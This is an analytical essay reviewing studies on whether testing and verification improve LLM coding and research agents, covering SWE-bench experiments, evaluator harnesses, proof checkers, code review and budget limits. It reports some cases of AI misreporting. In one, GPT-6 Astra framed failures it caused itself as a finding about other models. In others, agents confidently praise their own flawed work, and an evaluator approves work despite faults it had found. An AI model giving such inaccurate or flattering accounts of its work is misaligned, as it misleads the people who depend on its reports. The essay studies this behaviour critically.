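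*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies the new tests that agents write while working on a bug. The researchers used Mini-SWE-agent to run six models on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Mini-SWE-agent's standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but doesn't require it.

The table also separates assertions from print statements in the new tests. An assertion stops the program with an error if a condition is false. A print statement only displays a value, so the model has to check whether the value is wrong. The last column covers the solved tasks for which the agent wrote tests.

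| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Resolve rate | Prints and assertions per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 74.4% | 25.0 and 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.6% | 74.2% | 4.3 and 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 71.8% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.4% | 63.4% | 20.7 and 2.9 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 34.1 and 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 89.2% | 60.0% | 16.4 and 3.5 |

GPT-5.2 wrote a test file for three of the 500 bugs and still came within 3 points of the best model. Chen and colleagues counted only new files whose names follow the usual pattern for tests, so GPT-5.2 could also have checked its work with short scripts under other names or by running existing tests. In the public traces, which used the same harness, it ran tests twice per task.

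Each model wrote new tests about as often for the bugs it solved as for the bugs it didn't. Agents ran their tests more often on the bugs they failed to solve (6.5 times, compared with 4.9 for solved bugs), probably because harder bugs lead to more trial and error.

There were three to nine times as many prints as assertions, and roughly three quarters of the prints displayed a returned value or some other content. Many of these "tests" are therefore closer to exploration than to verification. Printing values can help an agent work out what the code does, but it is a weaker final check because the model has to recognise a wrong value itself. The assertions don't always test much either, since 15% to 20% of them only check that something exists or has the right type.

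The researchers then changed the prompt. They told the two models that had written the fewest tests to write at least one new test file, and told two of the others to write none.

| Model and instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as intended | Bugs solved | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 322 | 359 → 359 | +5.5% | +9.0% | +19.8% |
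| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 185 | 371 → 366 | −2.8% | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, write none | 342 | 317 → 304 | −35.4% | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner, write none | 376 | 300 → 291 | −24.5% | −32.9% | −14.0% |

None of the four changes in bugs solved was statistically significant. The changes in cost were clearly significant for three of the models, but not for Gemini.

GPT-5.2's results show how much outcomes vary by chance between runs. Among the 322 bugs for which it newly wrote tests, 18 went from failure to success and 18 from success to failure, so 11% changed. Among the 175 bugs for which it wrote no test in either run, nine changed in each direction, or 10%, so rerunning the agent changed the outcome about as often as adding tests did.

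The two models that stopped writing tests may have solved fewer bugs as a result. On the 376 bugs where DeepSeek's tests disappeared, 49 solutions were lost and 29 gained. Chen and colleagues call the net loss of 20 small relative to the change in behaviour, but it is 5.3 percentage points and would be statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03). However, these bugs were selected by what the agent did after the prompt changed, and the remaining 124 showed a net gain of 11. The safer comparison, over all 500 bugs, shows a loss of 2.2 points across both models, which could easily be chance and could just as well be real.

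The researchers also looked for bugs where tests seemed to matter. They found eight that some model solved only after it was told to write tests and that a different model stopped solving once its tests were gone. Most were small bugs with precise expected behaviour or an explicit edge case, where one would expect a test to help. But given how many bugs met each condition, about five would meet both by chance, and more if borderline bugs are the ones whose results keep changing. The idea that tests help with such bugs is plausible but has little evidence so far.

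### Why failed fixes had passed the agents' own tests

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why tests made so little difference. One is that agents rarely needed them to find the bug. In the tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without tests, it chose a correct file to edit about 98% of the time in either setting. It ran the code before its first edit in 55% of those tasks, and only half of those runs returned anything that pointed to the bug.

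The other is that the agents' tests passed on wrong fixes. Among the bugs that an agent failed to fix in either setting, the researchers looked at the attempts in which it had run tests after its first edit. Claude Code had seen at least one of its tests pass in 65 of 80 such attempts (81%), and Codex in all 52. (The paper's tables disagree about the number of failed bugs, so these percentages are approximate.)

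It is tempting to read this as a detection rate of 19% or less, but it isn't one. Suppose 100 first drafts are wrong, the tests flag 60 of them, and the agent repairs all 60. Every one of the 40 remaining failures has passed the agent's tests, so the figure is 100% although the detection rate is 60%. If every detected error gets repaired, it is 100% at any detection rate below one. In general, with detection rate *d* and repair rate *r*, a single check leaves failures of which a share of

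(1 − *d*) / (1 − *dr*)

had passed. With the rates that Luo and colleagues measured on terminal tasks, 61.43% and 49.36%, that comes to 55%.

The criterion is also loose, because one passing test at any point after the first edit is enough. An old test unrelated to the bug would count, as would a test that passed before the agent's last change.

Of Claude Code's test runs after its first edit, 49% passed when it fixed the bug and 41% passed when it didn't. For Codex, the figures were 52% and 56%. These counts include runs on half-finished work, but they suggest that a pass gave the agents very little evidence that the fix was right. Another 15% to 34% of the runs failed because of environment problems, such as a missing module, which gave no evidence either way.

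The likely explanation is that the same model wrote the fix and chose the tests. Suppose an agent repairs the leap-year bug on the mistaken assumption that every fourth year is a leap year. It will write a test for February 29, 2028, which will pass however many times the agent runs it, but not one for the year 2100, which the hidden tests include.

OpenCode failed differently from the commercial agents. It ran tests after an edit in only about half of its failed tasks, and a test passed in only 11% of those. The test results showed that something was wrong, but OpenCode couldn't fix it. In terms of the decision rule, the commercial agents had trouble detecting faults, while OpenCode's small model had trouble repairing them. Running more tests of the same kind helps with neither problem.

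### What these experiments could have missed

Lin and colleagues conclude that testing helps coding agents mainly on particular tasks, and that agents should weigh the benefit against the cost. The data don't establish that restricting tests does no harm, let alone that testing is wasted on coding agents.

The main problem is that each comparison covers only 100 bugs, so a difference could be large without being statistically significant. On Verified, Claude Code solved nine bugs only with tests and six only without them, which gives testing a benefit of 3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +11. Pooling the four comparisons for the commercial agents narrows the interval to about −2 to +4, but this is somewhat too narrow because both agents worked on the same bugs.

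The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which is the right test here because it checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here 5 points. Only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, passed. In the stricter versions of the experiment, Claude Code's gap on Verified grew from 3 points to 4 with test commands blocked, and to 4.8 on the 84 bugs where it had obeyed the prompt completely. None of these gaps is significant, but all of them on this benchmark are in the same direction.

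When the results on Verified are broken down by the size of the correct fix, Claude Code solved six more of the 87 simpler bugs, which need changes in at most three places, with tests than without. Of the 13 most complex bugs, it solved three with tests and six without. The researchers suggest that test output distracts an agent from a fix that needs an overview of the code. That may be so, but a difference of three bugs is too small to settle the matter.

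The choice of tasks also makes a small effect more likely. The bugs come from popular open-source projects such as Django, which are in every current model's training data, and they are the first 100 in a benchmark's standard order rather than a random sample. Between 54% and 66% of the commercial agents' attempts consisted of a single edit. When a company's private code wasn't in the training data, running it may be the only way for an agent to learn how it behaves.

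Models may even have seen the solutions in training. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's argument from February 2026 that contamination and flaws in SWE-bench Verified have made its scores hard to interpret. An agent that remembers the fix doesn't need tests, so contamination would make testing look less useful than it is.

Lin and colleagues offer two replies, but neither rules out memorization. The first is that agents seldom produced identical fixes with and without tests (24% of the time for Claude Code and 1% for Codex). This rules out word-for-word recitation as the main mechanism, but a model can remember roughly what the fix was and write it differently each time. The second is that the small Qwen model's training data ended before Verified was published. But Verified is a selection from an older benchmark, built from bugs that developers had already fixed in public, so the model could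 have seen the fixes anyway. OpenCode also solved only 6% to 14% of bugs with or without tests, which left little room for a difference to appear.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these experiments. Neither study shows whether newer models need tests less because their first drafts are better, or benefit from them more because they write better tests and fix more of the bugs they find.

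### How large a loss would cancel the saving

The uncertainty matters more when a failed fix is expensive. On Verified, Claude Code used 128,000 input tokens and 39,000 output tokens per task when unrestricted, and 48,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens when prohibited from running tests. At Sonnet 4.5's list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and without caching, a task costs $0.97 unrestricted and $0.37 without tests, so prohibiting tests saves $0.60 per task.

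If a failed fix costs the customer $20, a true loss of 3 percentage points costs 0.03 × $20 = $0.60 per task, which exactly cancels the saving. In general, the break-even loss is the saving divided by the cost of a failure. The next table repeats the calculation at the prices of two current models. The Opus 5.5 rates were given earlier, and the Fable 5.2 rates come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The calculation assumes that the newer models would use as many tokens as Sonnet 4.5 did, which is only a rough guess.

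| Prices per million tokens | Saving per task | Break-even if a failure costs $20 | If it costs $50 | If it costs $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 and $15 (Sonnet 4.5) | $0.60 | 3.0 points | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
| $4 and $20 (Opus 5.5) | $0.80 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |
| $8 and $40 (Fable 5.2) | $1.60 | 8.0 points | 3.2 points | 0.8 points |

Most of these break-even points are well inside the interval of −5 to +11, so the experiment can't show whether Claude Code's tests were worth their cost. Given how often outcomes differed between the two settings, it would take about 1,300 bugs to reliably detect a 3-point loss and more than 8,000 to detect a 1.2-point loss.

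The saving is also uncertain. Caching would reduce the part that comes from input tokens, but output tokens account for $0.36 of it. On the other hand, 128,000 input tokens is very few for an agent that resends its conversation with every call. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues read between 243,000 and 668,000 per task under the standard prompt. If the count for Claude Code leaves out text that the model read from the cache, the real saving was somewhat larger.

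Prohibiting Codex from running tests on Verified saved less than 1% of its tokens, so almost any real loss in performance would outweigh the saving.

Time may matter more than tokens. On Verified, Claude Code finished 11 minutes sooner without tests. Those 11 minutes are worth far more than 60 cents to a developer waiting for the fix, but they may be worth nothing to one who has moved on to other work.

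### Checking outside the benchmarks

Claude Code fixed nearly two thirds of the benchmark bugs without running a test. When first attempts are that good, testing catches fewer errors. First attempts are often worse on open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI gave models real tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard.

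In an earlier round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about what those models can do. Reading a few of the empty outputs would probably have exposed the mistake for a few cents. Epoch did not vary how much the models checked their work, so the study can't be used to estimate how many of their errors more checking would have prevented. But in this case, a check doesn't seem to have been too expensive.

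Developers and coding agents usually propose changes to shared software projects as pull requests, which others review before merging. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents and found test changes in 49.6% of those that changed code. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that tests in agents' pull requests have become more common over time. Pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete, but reviewers merged them at about the same rate as those without. If that relationship is causal, including tests does little to help an agent's pull request get merged.

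Pull requests that involve a coding agent change tests at least as often as those by people alone. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved an agent with 95,759 that showed no sign of one, in 391 Java projects. Test code changed in 60.1% of the first group and 59.4% of the second. These overall rates don't account for agents being more common in some projects than in others. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. In a project where 60% of human pull requests change tests, that would correspond to about 71% with an agent.

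These figures measure something different from the test runs in the benchmark experiments, because an agent can run a project's tests twenty times and leave no trace in the pull request, and a test in a pull request may have been a developer's idea. But tests that stay in a project can catch mistakes in later changes, a benefit that resolve rates don't measure.

How many bugs the agents' tests catch depends on which code they run. Dipongkor and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the new code that runs during the tests. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests raised coverage in only 35.9% of cases in Java and 22.5% in Python. Milanese and colleagues report from the same study that existing tests already covered 61.5% of the added lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, so Python had more untested code left to cover.

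Milanese and colleagues found no difference in test coverage between changes with and without an agent in the 95 projects they could build and run. However, pull requests involving an agent added new tests more often and modified or deleted existing ones less often. Adding a test is fairly self-contained, while changing one requires understanding what it was meant to check. They also cite a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues, in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode could repair tests that failed after a change to the program. The agents did worst on tests that still passed but didn't check the new behaviour, since the test output showed no sign of a problem.

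## Where spending more on checking improves the result

Restricting tests made little difference to how many bugs coding agents fixed. But in those experiments the commercial agents' first fixes were usually right, and each agent chose its own tests. Spending more on checking has sometimes improved results a lot when the task was harder for the model or the check depended less on the model's own judgment.

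### A game that looked finished

Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes an experiment at Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.5. The request was one sentence long and asked for a program for making 2D video games, with a level editor, an editor for the characters' images and a mode for playing the result. First a single agent built it alone. Then a harness with three agents worked from the same sentence:

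- The *planner* expanded it into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work.
- The *generator* wrote the program, one feature at a time.
- The *evaluator* opened the running program in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and graded it. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the work went back to the generator with a list of faults.

Before each round, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. The round for the level editor alone had 27 acceptance criteria.

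| Run | Time | Cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | The editors opened, but the game ignored all input |
| Three agents | 6 hours | $200 | The game was playable, with some flaws in its physics and level design |

The evaluator's reports were specific enough to act on. In one, it noted that the rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. In another, it traced a failed request to the order in which the program defined its web addresses. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, add that the second fault had passed the unit tests, which check pieces of code in isolation, and appeared only when the evaluator used the program.

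The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking. It includes only one run of each kind, and the harness also had a planner, worked from a much more ambitious specification and cost 22 times as much. For the same $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best program, although somebody would have had to try all of them.

Someone could also have discovered that the cheap version was broken without spending an extra $191. Pressing an arrow key would have revealed the problem, and a full evaluator session cost $3 to $4 in a later run. A fairer test of checking would give the single agent one such session and let it fix the problems the evaluator found.

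### The price of acting on a check

That later run used a simplified harness and the newer Opus 4.6 to build a music production program that runs in a browser. The generator worked in one long session instead of ten rounds, and the evaluator tested the program only at the end.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
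| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The three evaluations made up 8% of the cost, and acting on the first two made up another 34%. In the first round, the evaluator found that users couldn't move sound clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. In the second, it found that the record button recorded nothing. These were missing features rather than small mistakes, so they had to be built.

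In this run, the cost of the repairs mattered more than the cost of the checks. The report cost $3 and the work that followed cost $37. The report would have been of little use to a customer who wouldn't have paid $37 for working instruments.

The fall from $200 to about $125 isn't a measured saving from checking less often. The two runs built different programs with different models.

### Why agents praise their own work

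Rajasekaran built a separate evaluator because agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can show that the agent is wrong.

The experiment didn't isolate the cause. Part of it is probably that an agent reviewing its own work still has in its context the assumptions that led to the mistake. Training may also contribute. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that when their model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They argue that rewarding models for correct final answers doesn't teach them to judge whether an argument is valid.

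A separate evaluator starts with its own instructions and without the generator's history, but that didn't make it strict. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed edge cases. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that differed from his own, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds of this, the grading seemed reasonable. In the terms used earlier, he was raising the detection rate *d* by hand, and the $200 doesn't include his working time.

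He found this much easier than making the generator critical of itself. Shao and colleagues did the latter, but they had to train for it. Leaving aside a requirement on format, their reward for a proof with an attached self-assessment was

*R* = 0.76 · *R*(proof) + 0.24 · *R*(assessment).

A trained verifier scores the proof as 0, 0.5 or 1. The second term of the reward multiplies how close the model's own score is to the verifier's by how accurate its list of faults is, as judged by a model. If the model rates a worthless proof as perfect, the reward is 0. If it rates that proof as worthless and describes the faults correctly, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof that the model rates as correct gets the full reward of 1.

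After this training, the model's proofs improved as the researchers allowed more rounds of self-review, up to the maximum of eight. For the hardest problems, they started with 64 proofs and 64 verdicts on each, or 4,096 verdicts before the first revision. They stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds of revision. With this procedure the model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam 2024 competition, where the best human score was 90. Newer models have long overtaken this one, and the final scores don't separate the effect of checking from the effect of writing so many proofs. But the result shows that a model can learn to judge its own proofs usefully.

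### Tasks at the edge of what the model can do

When Rajasekaran moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the evaluator became less useful. The generator could now reliably do some tasks alone that had previously needed the evaluator's feedback, and for those tasks the evaluator was "unnecessary overhead". The evaluator still helped with parts of a program that were at the limit of the model's ability, such as the silent record button.

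The decision rule predicts this when the probability of an error, *p*, falls, although the evidence is one engineer's impression and not a count of errors. Both models are now several generations old. Developers using a harness tuned for an old model may therefore be paying for checks that no longer find anything, while users give the new model larger tasks that need checks nobody has written yet.

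*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) shows how much checking can help on hard questions. MiroThinker is a research agent that searches the web. Its H1 version adds a local verifier, which prompts the agent to look for other possibilities and gather feedback at individual steps, and a global verifier, which reviews the collected evidence and sends the agent back if there isn't enough. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are very hard to find, the local verifier alone raised accuracy from 32.1% to 58.5% on 295 questions that the ordinary agent often failed. It also cut the number of steps per question from 1,185 to 211, because the agent spent less effort on unproductive searches.

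That gain may be overstated. If the researchers took the 32.1% from the same runs they used to pick the hard questions, some of the improvement would have appeared on any second try.

### Spending curves for research agents

On the full BrowseComp benchmark, MiroThinker scored 74.0% without the verifiers. H1 scored 85.9% at 16 times the base compute, a gain of about 12 points, and 88.2% at 64 times, a further gain of 2.3. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary agent that uses 16 times the compute on repeated attempts, so the verifiers may account for only part of the improvement.

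The same system gained almost nothing on long reports. Across 50 research requests, the overall score rose from 77.5 to 78.0, and the factual accuracy score from 78.5 to 79.1. An agent can check a short BrowseComp answer against each clue in the question, but a report contains many claims, and no single search can show whether the whole report is good.

More rounds of checking can also undo part of the gain from earlier rounds. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent up to ten rounds of feedback on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy rose from about 52% to 60.1% in the fourth round, then fell to about 59%. On a Chinese search benchmark, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds and ended at 44%. On BrowseComp, which was far too hard for this model, it rose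 from 5% to 10% and ended at 9%.

Wan and colleagues' verifier summarises the agent's run, compares the summary with a list of typical failures, and then looks up the answers to at most three specific questions, such as whether a cited source contains the claim. They compared it with two simpler verifiers on 90 answers, 42 of them wrong. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the precision and accuracy they report.

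| Verifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A judge that looks nothing up | 14% | 0% |
| An agent that checks without pointed questions | 48% | 6% |
| Pointed questions with look-ups | 71% | 21% |

The agent in the second row tended to work through the whole question again and made the same mistakes as the first agent. Specific questions avoid much of this repetition and cost less. But even the best verifier rejected one correct answer in five, which explains the shape of the curve. In the early rounds, there are many wrong answers to catch. Later, the remaining errors are ones the verifier can't catch or the agent can't fix, while the agent keeps replacing rejected correct answers with wrong ones. Stopping at the third or fourth round worked best.

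*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found that access to evidence mattered in a similar way for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The researchers had each of several kinds of verifier judge a finished task repeatedly, then took its majority verdict. Repetition helped most when the verifier could use tools to inspect the computer itself, probably because it could then check the same result in different ways, making its votes less likely to share an error.

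### Asking an agent to test more

All these systems changed who did the checking or what the checker could see, which is much more expensive than adding a sentence to the prompt.

In September 2026, a programmer had OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, write software for the compression format Zstd from its specification. The programmer compared 26 prompts and four longer instruction files. One prompt gave no advice on testing. The others named techniques, such as writing the tests first or feeding the program random inputs, or tools, such as software for proving properties of code. Each of the 30 conditions had 80 runs at medium reasoning effort and 80 at "xhigh". The programmer plotted the average cost against the share of runs in which the software passed every hidden test.

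No condition did dramatically better than the rest, and 21 of the 29 with an added instruction scored below the plain request. The joke instruction to "make no mistakes" scored slightly above the plain request, so the exact order means little. An instruction to audit the finished code gave the best correctness at xhigh but was below average at medium, and it raised the cost substantially. One of the instruction files made runs 26% more expensive at medium and 41% more expensive at xhigh, without making the software more correct. Extra instructions didn't always raise the cost, since a few conditions were cheaper than average.

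The agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway. *Differential testing*, for example, involves giving independent versions of a program the same input and comparing the results. The agents did something similar in 135 of 160 runs, but none built two full versions. Where the method could have caught a bug, they wrote the same code twice, with the same bug in both copies.

A test is worthless if its input cannot expose the bug. In parts of a Zstd file, for example, the program has to read the bits in the opposite order from the one in which it wrote them. Agents often forgot the reversal and then tested their code on a palindrome, a sequence that is the same forwards and backwards, so the test passed whether or not the code reversed anything. One agent listed the reversal as a risk, worked out the expected result separately and audited the code, but still delivered the bug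 because its test input was a palindrome.

Most random inputs were wasted because the program being tested rejected nearly all of them early as invalid. In 10 of the 160 runs that used random inputs, the agent generated inputs with the structure of real data, and it found real bugs in five of those 10.

### What a proof checker adds

When a mathematical proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer can verify every step without sharing the model's mistakes. This largely removes the false-alarm problem, so the remaining question is how to use the checker's output.

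*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 244 competition problems with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model. Every method started with the same five attempts per problem, and the later methods worked only on the 69 problems that remained unsolved.

| Method | Problems solved | Total model cost | Cost per problem solved after the five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 55.7% | $0.40 | – |
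| Five attempts | 71.7% | $0.67 | – |
| Then proof sketches, without showing the model any feedback from Lean | 72.5% | $2.54 | 94 cents |
| Then new attempts after written reflection on Lean's errors | 84.0% | $3.15 | 8 cents |
| Then one step at a time, with backtracking | 85.7% | $2.99 | 7 cents |
| Then VERITAS | 86.9% | $1.44 | 2 cents |

Lean checked the proofs in every row, but the methods differed in the feedback the model received when a proof was rejected. Spending another $1.87 on search solved two more problems when the model received no feedback from Lean, while similar spending solved 30 or more when it received the error messages.

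VERITAS was cheapest because it discarded less of each rejected proof. When Lean rejects a proof at some line, the system keeps the verified steps before that line and asks the model to continue from there. It also tries replacing the failed step with standard proof steps, which solved ten of its 37 additional problems without calling the model again. The dollar figures exclude the machine time for running Lean.

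However, Acharya and colleagues didn't test the simplest alternative, spending the same money on more fresh attempts. At the average price of the first five attempts, the $0.77 that VERITAS's search cost would have bought roughly twenty more at each unsolved problem.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, made that comparison with two smaller models, giving them four tries at each of a set of difficult Lean problems. Fresh attempts did at least as well as repair. The table gives the number of problems solved.

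| What the model saw | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem and an instruction to prove it | 45 | 34 |
| Also its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Also its own failed proof and Lean's error | 40 | 12 |
| Also a failed proof of a different theorem | 42 | 33 |

Showing each model its own failed proof made both perform much worse, apparently because they copied it. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced the failed proof in 61% of its attempts and Qwen in 17%, but both rarely copied a failed proof of a different theorem. Adding the error message reversed most of the decline for Qwen and none of it for DeepSeek-Prover.

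Li and Li also let the models continue for up to 64 attempts on 11 problems each. Qwen succeeded 44.5% of the time when repairing with error messages and 62.8% with fresh attempts, though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance. For DeepSeek-Prover, the rates were 24.5% with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts. Repair also uses more input tokens per attempt because the prompt includes the history. For Qwen, it used about 9,100, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. When both methods were limited to 200,000 tokens, repair trailed fresh attempts by 26 points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover.

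Repair may work better in VERITAS because its models are stronger and because they continue from steps that Lean has verified, rather than from a whole proof that contains an error. Neither experiment separates these two explanations. When an agent has a reliable test, a failed check can be a reason to start again with the old attempt removed from the context. If a harness only ever prompts for corrections, its developers can't learn whether restarting would be cheaper.

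### What automated code review finds

Companies run evaluator agents on real code at large scale. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to confirm each finding, and rank the remaining findings by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average, and larger changes get more agents.

| Size of the change | Reviews with at least one finding | Average number of findings |
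| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

These figures come from Anthropic's own projects, where engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. It makes sense to spend more on reviewing large changes, since the reviewer is far more likely to find something in them. But it found more per line in small changes, which average more than one finding per 100 lines, compared with less than 0.75 for large ones. Either large changes contain fewer errors per line, or the reviewer misses a greater share of those errors.

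*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at OpenAI. It reviews every internal pull request, according to a talk by Trębacz (2025) with the same title, and over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. A reviewer that could read the whole project did clearly better than one that saw only the changed lines. Reading the whole project uses more input tokens, but it lets the reviewer notice when a change breaks something elsewhere.

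ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. This is a stricter measure than Anthropic's 1%, because a developer can ignore a comment without marking it as wrong. It is still imperfect, because a correct comment may concern something too small to fix.

OpenAI tuned its reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though it would miss more bugs, so that developers would keep reading its comments. This lowers both *f* and *d* in the decision rule. The choice makes sense when a false alarm takes up ten minutes of an engineer's time and most bugs are cheap to fix later, but not for code where a single missed bug is very expensive. The rates of accepted comments aren't enough to determine which case applies, because calculating *d* also requires a count of the bugs the reviewer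 missed.

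## How token and context limits cut checking short

An agent can run another check only if it has budget left. Final checks come after most of the work, so they are the first to be cut when a task takes longer than expected.

### What happens at each limit

| Limit | Who sets it | What the agent sees | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on turns, tokens or dollars | The developer, in the harness | Nothing, unless the harness adds it to the prompt | The harness stops or pauses the run |
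| Advisory token budget | The developer | A countdown of the remaining tokens | The model tries to wrap up, but can overrun |
| Subscription usage limit | The provider | Usually nothing | The provider refuses requests until the limit resets |
| Context window | The provider | A running count on some Claude models, mostly older ones | The harness shortens the history, or the model stops |

A turn is one pass through the agent loop, in which the model acts and gets a result. Caps differ in how abruptly they end a run. Docker's *Budget* describes optional caps on money, tokens and working time. When a run crosses one, the software stops it and reports which cap was crossed.

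Agents that Anthropic hosts pause when they reach a spending cap. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent a cap of 10 cents. The session paused at 12 cents because the platform lets the request that crosses the cap finish. By then the agent had run some searches but written nothing. After Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from the same point and finished for $1.83 in total. A developer can use such a pause to decide whether to pay for final checks.

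Whether a cap is set in tokens, turns or dollars affects which checks an agent can run. A long test log uses up many tokens, but a turn cap counts a one-line check the same as a full test suite, so an agent can run out of turns after spending hardly any money. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding benchmark, limited agents to 30 turns and $1 per round and showed them how much of each they had used. Some models often ran out of turns, but the agents almost never reached the dollar cap.

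A subscription limit covers everything a customer does in a period, so heavy use in the morning can leave nothing for testing in the afternoon. hesreallyhim's *context awareness visualizer* describes a plugin that can show Claude how much of its five-hour and seven-day limits it has used, but this display is off by default. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that when the provider refused a session, the researchers at first waited for the limit to reset and later reran the session through another service. A user without a second service may be left with an untested draft.

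Most current Claude models have a context window of 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. If a prompt alone is longer than that, the provider returns an error. If the model reaches the limit while writing, it stops there.

### Why the last checks suffer most

Suppose an agent needs 30 turns for the work and 10 for final checks. A cap of 32 turns leaves enough for all of the work but removes 8 of the 10 checking turns. Hard tasks use more of the budget before the checks begin, so a cap tends to remove checks from the tasks where errors are most likely.

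Turn limits also cut off vague tasks, which take more turns. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) first stopped every run at 60 turns, and this cut off tasks with sparse instructions most often. It then repeated the 112 affected runs with a limit of 120 turns, and 108 finished.

An advisory token budget can weaken late checks without cutting them off. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that falls with everything new the model reads or writes. One 20,000-token test log would use almost a third of the 64,000-token budget in its example. The model also thinks less as the budget runs down, so it thinks least during a final review, which consists mostly of thinking.

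However, much of what agents do at the end of a run achieves little. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and scored the intermediate fixes with the hidden tests. Qwen3.6-27B spent 42% of the run's cost after seeing one of its tests pass when the harness was Mini-SWE-agent, and 66% when it was SWE-agent. In Mini-SWE-agent, 80–87% of these runs ended with the fix unchanged.

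Yang and colleagues then tried a rule that ends the run once the same fix has passed the agent's tests twice. In 386 new runs with Mini-SWE-agent, it saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the resolve rate by 1.0 point, though the true loss could be more than 2 points. With SWE-agent, the loss was 2.8 points, because that agent more often changed its fix after the second pass. Unlike this rule, a cap on turns or money ends the run whether or not any test has passed.

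### Limiting the number of turns

A run's cost depends largely on its number of turns. In *TurnCost* (2026), turn count accounted for 84% of the variation in log cost between runs, while the size of tool outputs accounted for 4%.

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested turn limits on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each model without a limit, then repeated the tasks with limits at the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of the turns it had used. For Claude Sonnet 4, these were about 64, 52 and 44 turns. After every step, the agent received a count of its remaining turns. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the total cost of all 100 tasks.

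| Turn limit | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
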